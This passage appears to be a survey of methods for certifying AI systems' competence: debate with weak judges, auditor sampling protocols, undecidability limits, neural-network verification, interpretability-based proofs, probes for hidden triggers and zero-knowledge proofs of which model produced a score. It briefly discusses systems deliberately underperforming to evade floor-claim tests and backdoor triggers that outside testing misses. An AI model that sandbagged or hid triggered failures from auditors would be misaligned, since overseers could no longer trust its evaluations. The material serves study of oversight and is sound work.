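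An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. Stability is measured by a number ρ (rho), such that if each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of changing. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. Overturning a random quarter of those 200 would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. Now suppose a proof has 100 steps that must all be right, and one faulty step that is equally likely to be any of them. Each step has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong, but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 100.

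The protocol therefore favours conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence over long chains of reasoning. It rejects a true claim if the only efficient argument for it is unstable, so it gives up some completeness to stay sound. It is also far from practical. With a ρ of 4 and five levels of argument, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096 of a point. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts at each level. For ten parts, this factor is about a billion. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem.

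### Experiments with debate

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The advantage shrank when the judges could see the text, which suggests that the debaters had helped partly by quoting it. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker judges with stronger debaters on mathematics, programming and logic, and found smaller gains or none.

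Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the reason. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer argue for its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers a program could check. They scored judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by accepting everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

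| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge checked (without / with critic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
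| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% / 53% |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. In the other three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written. The gain for the larger Qwen models depends partly on the prompt, since a simpler one reduced it to 7.3 points.

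Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. None of the puzzle pairs failed, so the type of task may explain part of the difference. The results still give a certifier reason to test the critic and the judge separately on problems with known answers before relying on debate, although it can't do this for questions that nobody can grade.

The experiment is weak evidence for the theory of debate, because the theory relies on narrowing a dispute over many rounds. In 94 to 99 percent of cases in the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate. Their scores were within three points of the critic's. The judges' accuracy seems to have come from the critic, so on these tasks a certifier can't expect to do much better than the best critic available.

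In a 2025 study, Engels and colleagues had weaker systems oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate, and rated both sides on a scale like the one used for chess players. At a given gap in ability, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games they succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. Training the debaters may help. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters to win made judges more accurate, whereas training a single adviser to persuade did not.

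### From single answers to a claim of breadth

A proof that two graphs differ certifies one answer, and PAC verification certifies one precisely stated property of a model. The claim "this system is broadly capable" is too vague to prove in this way. A certifier first has to choose a task distribution and a grading rule, and restate the claim as a rate, such as "the system succeeds on at least 95 percent of these tasks".

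In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026), the model's owner acts as the prover and grades a large random sample, and an auditor checks a small part of it. Suppose a model succeeds on 94 percent of 10,000 tasks but its owner reports 95 percent. If the owner has to publish every grade, at least 100 of them must be false. By the rule of three, an auditor who regrades 300 at random will find a false one about 95 percent of the time.

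In general, to detect an overstatement of size *g*, the auditor must grade a number of answers proportional to 1/*g* instead of 1/*g*². Couteau and colleagues proved that the auditor still needs about 1/*g*² fresh tasks from real use, unless the success rate is close to 0 or 100 percent, and that no conversation with the owner can reduce that number. The auditor can avoid collecting these tasks by using computer-generated ones, which a public lottery draw can select after the owner has fixed the model. Any number of auditors can then check the same set of grades. But the certificate covers only the tasks that the generator produces, which may differ from what users ask.

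The owner and auditor must also grade answers nearly the same way. If they honestly disagree about 3 percent of answers, Couteau and colleagues' protocol works only when *g* is more than 6 percentage points. That might be acceptable for office work with clear instructions, but graders of business strategies probably disagree far more often. The guarantee no longer holds if the owner can change the model after seeing the tasks.

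All these protocols assume that the prover wants to succeed, so they suit floor claims but not ceiling claims. In the graph test, a system that deliberately guesses gives the same replies as one that can't tell the graphs apart.

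## Inspection and formal proof from the system's weights

Someone who could read the adding machine's program would quickly find the hidden block of failures that outside testing would probably miss. A certifier with white-box access can hope to find hidden failures in a neural network the same way, although billions of weights are much harder to read than a short program. Ideally, the certifier would work out from the weights alone whether a claim holds for every task, including untested ones.

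### What no program can decide

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this result to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack.

No program can always tell competent systems from incompetent ones. Suppose such a checker existed. To find out whether some program P ever stops, someone could build a system that first runs P and then copies the behaviour of a competent system. This new system is competent if P stops, but never gets to its first task if P runs forever. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether P stops, and Turing proved that no program can do that for every P.

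Majumdar applies the theorem to AGI and concludes that no computable certifier, including the system itself, can be both sound and complete. He also calls self-improvement plans ill-posed if they rely on a system certifying its own generality.

But his definition admits only systems that stay within a budget of computing power, memory and time, and Rice's theorem does not cover such a restricted class. If the budget allows one hour per task, the certifier can stop any system after an hour and count the task as a failure. The system that first runs P therefore fails whenever P takes longer than an hour, whether or not P would eventually stop. If the task family is finite, the certifier could in principle run every task and calculate the exact result. This would be impractically slow for 10¹⁵ business letters, but the result is still computable, so the proof does not establish its conclusion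 for the systems his definition admits.

Some claims remain undecidable even for systems that always answer in time, if the task family is infinite and the time limit grows with the task. For example, a system might respond to task number *n* by running a program P for *n* steps and giving a wrong answer only if P has stopped by then. The claim that this system never fails is true only if P runs forever. The example requires a claim that allows no failures and an unlimited number of tasks, but real products limit the length of their inputs.

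Average-case claims are easier because the certifier can allow some slack. Suppose it must pass every system that succeeds at 95 percent of tasks or more, must reject every system below 94 percent, and may pass or reject those in between. About 6,200 random tests are enough to keep the chance of each kind of error below 5 percent, if the certifier can grade the answers.

A certifier can also avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem by sometimes answering "don't know". If it passes only systems for which it has found a proof, it is sound but incomplete. The theorem guarantees that such a certifier will fail to settle some programs, but those programs may be unlike any that a company would sell.

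Majumdar's result about self-certification adds little, because it concerns a procedure that would have to give the correct answer for every system. If a program that always prints "I am AGI" happens to be AGI, the statement is true, but nobody could learn anything from it.

### A certifier that must abstain

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, studied systems that may abstain. They call a system *accurate* if it never gives a false answer, and *trusted* if people assume it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They proved that no system can have all three properties.

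In the simplest case, a system A examines programs and answers "always stops", "does not always stop" or "don't know". A itself always finishes. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that takes the code of any program P and does the following:

1. G runs A on P.
2. If A answers "always stops", G runs P on P's own code and then returns a different result from P's.
3. If A gives any other answer, G stops immediately.

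If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly found that P stops. But A can't answer that G stops. If it did, G would run itself on its own code and return a different result from the one it returns, which is impossible. An accurate A therefore has to answer "don't know" about G. Anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that G always stops, so A falls short of human-level reasoning as Panigrahy and Sharan define it.

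The person's advantage over A comes entirely from assuming that A is accurate, and if that assumption is false, the person's proof may be worthless. If A could prove its own accuracy and follow the same short proof, it would reach the answer that it can't give. An accurate system that can follow this argument therefore can't prove its own accuracy. This formal limit on self-certification is closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

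A time limit does not fully remove the problem. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that has a short proof that it won't stop within T steps, but A can't settle the question without running for almost T steps. At a billion steps per second, 10¹⁸ steps take about 32 years. They also show that the problem remains for systems that give probabilities and may be wrong by up to 25 percentage points. For any such system, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99 percent and on which the system always abstains.

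All these problem cases contain a copy of the system that has to judge them. A developer could train A to recognise G, but the improved system would have a new G of its own. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst cases and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A certifier that abstains on such programs loses little completeness. The loss would matter more if examinees could call the certifier and change their behaviour according to its verdict. Panigrahy and Sharan think such calls may become plausible for general-purpose systems.

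### Proofs about small changes to an input

A single pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so it always stops. *Neural network verification* usually aims to prove that no input in a given set produces a bad output. The set might contain every image that differs from a particular photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and a bad output might be any incorrect label.

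Many networks are built from units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network takes a number *x* between −1 and 1, has two such units with inputs *x* and −*x*, and adds their outputs. We want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1, but this only shows that the sum is at most 2. The verifier can prove the claim by splitting it into two cases. If *x* is positive, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If *x* is zero or negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1.

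Each unit whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Good verifiers calculate tighter bounds first, then split into cases only where they need to.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of such networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one could also be used to solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Until recently, many computer scientists also believed that the hardest cases take exponential time, based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that this is true of a logic problem called 3-SAT. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so NP-completeness no longer supports the claim that exact verification needs exponential time. However, nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any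 NP-complete problem.

Katz and colleagues tried their method on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how much the tools have improved since then. The table shows how many questions the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled with a proof or a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions settled |
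|---|---|---|
| Safety of simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on its design and the question as well as its size, so the largest network was not the hardest. Some questions about VGGNet16, the largest, allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers had only two or three layers, but the benchmark's designers had removed the questions that a simple method could already answer.

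Only the questions about controllers covered every state the system could be in, and those networks had two to six inputs. Most of the other questions concerned small changes to particular inputs. A proof about such changes extends one test result to similar inputs, which is useful against an attacker who alters a few pixels but provides almost no evidence about a photograph of something else.

The guarantees can be fairly tight. One image classifier in the competition labelled 83.5 percent of 10,000 test images correctly. In tests before the competition, α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0 percent would keep the correct label however the pixel values changed, by up to 2/255 of their range. It ran out of time on another 6.6 percent, so the true figure is between 66.0 and 72.6 percent.

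These results also depend on the verifier being right. The organisers usually don't know the correct answers, so they generally mark a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about the transformers, 77 more than the overall winner. ACT may have been better at this task, but a faulty tool that always reported a proof would have got the same score, because the designers had removed nearly all questions with known counterexamples. On other networks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as wrong or unsupported, compared with one of the winner's.

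Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check, as Lean does for mathematics. Rounding would remain a problem, since many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real networks round their numbers. An input close to the boundary between two labels may get a different label on a real computer than it would under exact arithmetic.

Language models are even harder to verify. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness. Checking every input is also infeasible, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the text (*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, 2026).

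One alternative is to build models whose outputs can't change much when their inputs change slightly. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this would prevent a model from focusing sharply on the relevant part of a text, which many tasks require. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds for a real language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, but only on how its attention is distributed in single early layers for a few sample inputs. These bounds don't show whether GPT-2 answers any question correctly.

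### Guarantees from added noise

*Randomized smoothing* avoids analysing the network's units. The certifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and has the network classify them all. The most common label becomes the system's answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get that label, where *p* is more than one half, the answer cannot change for any image closer than

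R = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *p*. For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33, so R is about 1.16. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. The certifier must estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

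In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with a network of about 25 million parameters. They guaranteed a correct label for 49 percent of test images against any change smaller than 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image with 150,528 pixel values, shifts each value by only about a third of a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

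The method needs only black-box access, so it can handle networks too large for exact verification. But its guarantee applies to the network combined with noise, and producing each answer this way requires running the network many times. The guarantee also covers only small changes to individual inputs, so it provides little more evidence of broad competence than exact verification does.

### Proofs from an understanding of the model

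To prove a claim about a whole task distribution, a certifier must handle huge numbers of inputs together. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this by working out how a small model solves its task. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to recover a network's learned algorithm from its weights.

Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer and one attention head, the component that determines how much each input number influences the answer. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of inputs. The researchers found that the attention a number receives is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value, and that the model then copies the numbers it attends to. For example, 63 gets about 40 times as much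 attention as 60, so it dominates the result.

There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the researchers could find a model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. They then looked for shorter proofs. For this type of model, they showed that checking certain simpler inputs is enough to settle the rest. Each of these inputs contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and possibly one other. Even shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation and assumed that every unexplained part of the model reduces accuracy as much as possible.

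| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method needs roughly four million times less arithmetic than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs 16 times less arithmetic than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. All these proofs are valid, but the shorter ones guarantee less because the explanation leaves out small details of what the models do. Proofs were tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely.

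These results concern average success over the whole task distribution, including untested inputs, as a certificate of broad capability must. But the methods would be difficult to scale up. Even for a one-layer model, the computation in the second method grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is more than 10¹⁴ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Gross and colleagues identify a deeper obstacle in the small errors that an explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 parts of a model each add an error between −1 and 1. If the errors are independent and average zero, they mostly cancel, and the total will usually be between −10 and 10. Without information about how the errors combine, a proof must allow for a total as large as 100. In a model with many layers, these worst-case allowances can multiply until the proof guarantees nothing. When the researchers simplified each of four matrices separately,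 the bound became trivial even in their one-layer model, although the actual error was small. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work that uses compact proofs and treats them as a way to grade explanations of a model, since a better explanation yields a shorter or tighter proof. Grading explanations this way doesn't require large models, but certifying a modern language model would require either a much more complete explanation than anyone has produced or a weaker standard than proof. For a weaker standard, Gross and colleagues suggest estimates that assume typical errors rather than worst-case ones.

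### Probes and data from actual use

A certifier can also use internal activity without explaining the whole model. A *probe* is a small program that reads this activity and predicts something about it, such as whether an input has activated a hidden trigger. Srivastava, who had calculated how badly outside testing can miss rare triggers, also gives a bound for certifiers with a probe. To estimate a system's average loss in use to within ε, with a probability of error of at most η, it is supposed to be enough to collect

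*m* ≥ 18 / (γ²ε²) × ln(12/η)

inputs from actual use and the same number from the test distribution. The probe's quality, γ, is its accuracy on trigger inputs plus its accuracy on other inputs, minus 1. A probe that is 90 percent accurate on both has a γ of 0.8. If the certifier wants to be within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence, the formula requires about 61,700 inputs of each kind.

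The comparison with black-box testing is uneven because the certifier with the probe also gets data from actual use, which Srivastava's black-box certifiers don't. If a black-box certifier could grade the system's answers to 738 random requests from actual use, it could average the losses and reach the same precision with the same confidence. A probe might still help if the certifier could see those requests but not grade the answers.

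The proof of the bound also contains a mistake. Srivastava corrects for the probe's errors with a formula that ignores how many inputs the probe flags. Suppose triggers make up 10 percent of inputs, the system always fails on them and only on them, and the probe is 90 percent accurate on both kinds of input. The true average loss is 10 percent, but the method's estimate approaches 1.2 percent as the certifier collects more data. The number 61,700 is therefore unproven, though the mistake doesn't show that probes are useless.

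A certifier must also know how accurate its probe is, which requires examples of real triggers. These are hard to get when the certifier doesn't know what it is looking for. In Taylor and colleagues' audit, the auditors had access to the models' internal activity but still misclassified four of five models in the first round.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the missing specification

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A developer would supply a mathematical model of the system's environment and a specification of acceptable effects. A verifier would then prove, in a form others could check, that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof might instead establish only that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

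For an insulin pump, the model would describe how insulin, food and exercise affect a patient's blood sugar, and the specification might be that blood sugar never falls below a certain level. If the model left out exercise, a patient who went running could be harmed even if the proof were flawless. Critics have focused on this difference between the model and the world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that many of the dangers people most want to rule out involve things like human biology, which nobody can model precisely enough.

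Some researchers accept narrower guarantees. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes proving that an output meets a stated specification from proving that it is correct about the world. Its certificates can establish, for example, that the weighted coverage of the claims in an answer is exactly 82.3 percent, given the data that AI models supplied. They don't establish that a diagnosis is correct, because that would require a formal description of the world. If some of an answer's claims contradict each other, the method can keep the most valuable set of claims it can certify and record the ones it dropped.

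In certifying broad competence, specifying what to prove is a bigger problem than proving it. Gross and colleagues can in principle state a theorem about any measure of performance that has a formal definition, such as finding the largest of four numbers or winning at chess. But there is no agreed formal definition of a good business strategy, let alone of competence at most economically valuable work. AI systems can now write proofs of millions of lines, so proving is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. However, five experts had to judge whether a single theorem about Yang–Mills theory was the right one, and broad competence would require comparable judgements for thousands of kinds of work.

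A certifier could use a judge model as the specification and try to prove that the judge would approve at least 97 percent of the examinee's answers over the whole task distribution. Even if the proof succeeded, the approved answers would include any that the judge approved wrongly. The proof would also be harder because it would have to cover both networks together.

Formal guarantees suit narrow limits on behaviour better than they suit broad competence. "Never prescribe more than the legal maximum dose" is easy to specify, although an ordinary program could check every prescription before it reached the patient, without any proof about the weights. The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues is most useful where a harmful effect develops over many actions and the surroundings are simple enough to model, as in some control systems. It offers no way to specify broad competence, so certifiers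 still have to choose tasks and graders.

### Proving which model earned a score

Certifiers of broad competence will therefore continue to rely on test scores, and they often have to trust the developer about which model produced them. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers used. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's weights and then prove that a particular answer came from those weights without revealing them.

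*NanoZK* (2026) does this for language models, one layer at a time. Checking a proof for a 12-layer model smaller than GPT-2 took 41 seconds, or 4 seconds with 12 processes in parallel. For a model as wide as GPT-2, checking would take an estimated 6 minutes or so, or about 30 seconds in parallel. At 30 seconds each, checking 10,000 outputs would take about 83 hours. The proof system replaces some of the model's calculations with lookup tables, but this had no measurable effect on perplexity in tests on three small models.

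Each proof covers a single output, so to prove a benchmark score, the developer would also have to fix the list of questions in advance, account for every answer and show that the grading followed the stated rule. This would prevent a developer from reporting one model's score under another model's name, or from changing the model after seeing the questions. It would not correct a faulty test or reveal that the model had memorised the answers. A customer could ask for the same kind of proof with each answer, to check that the model in use is the one that earned the score.
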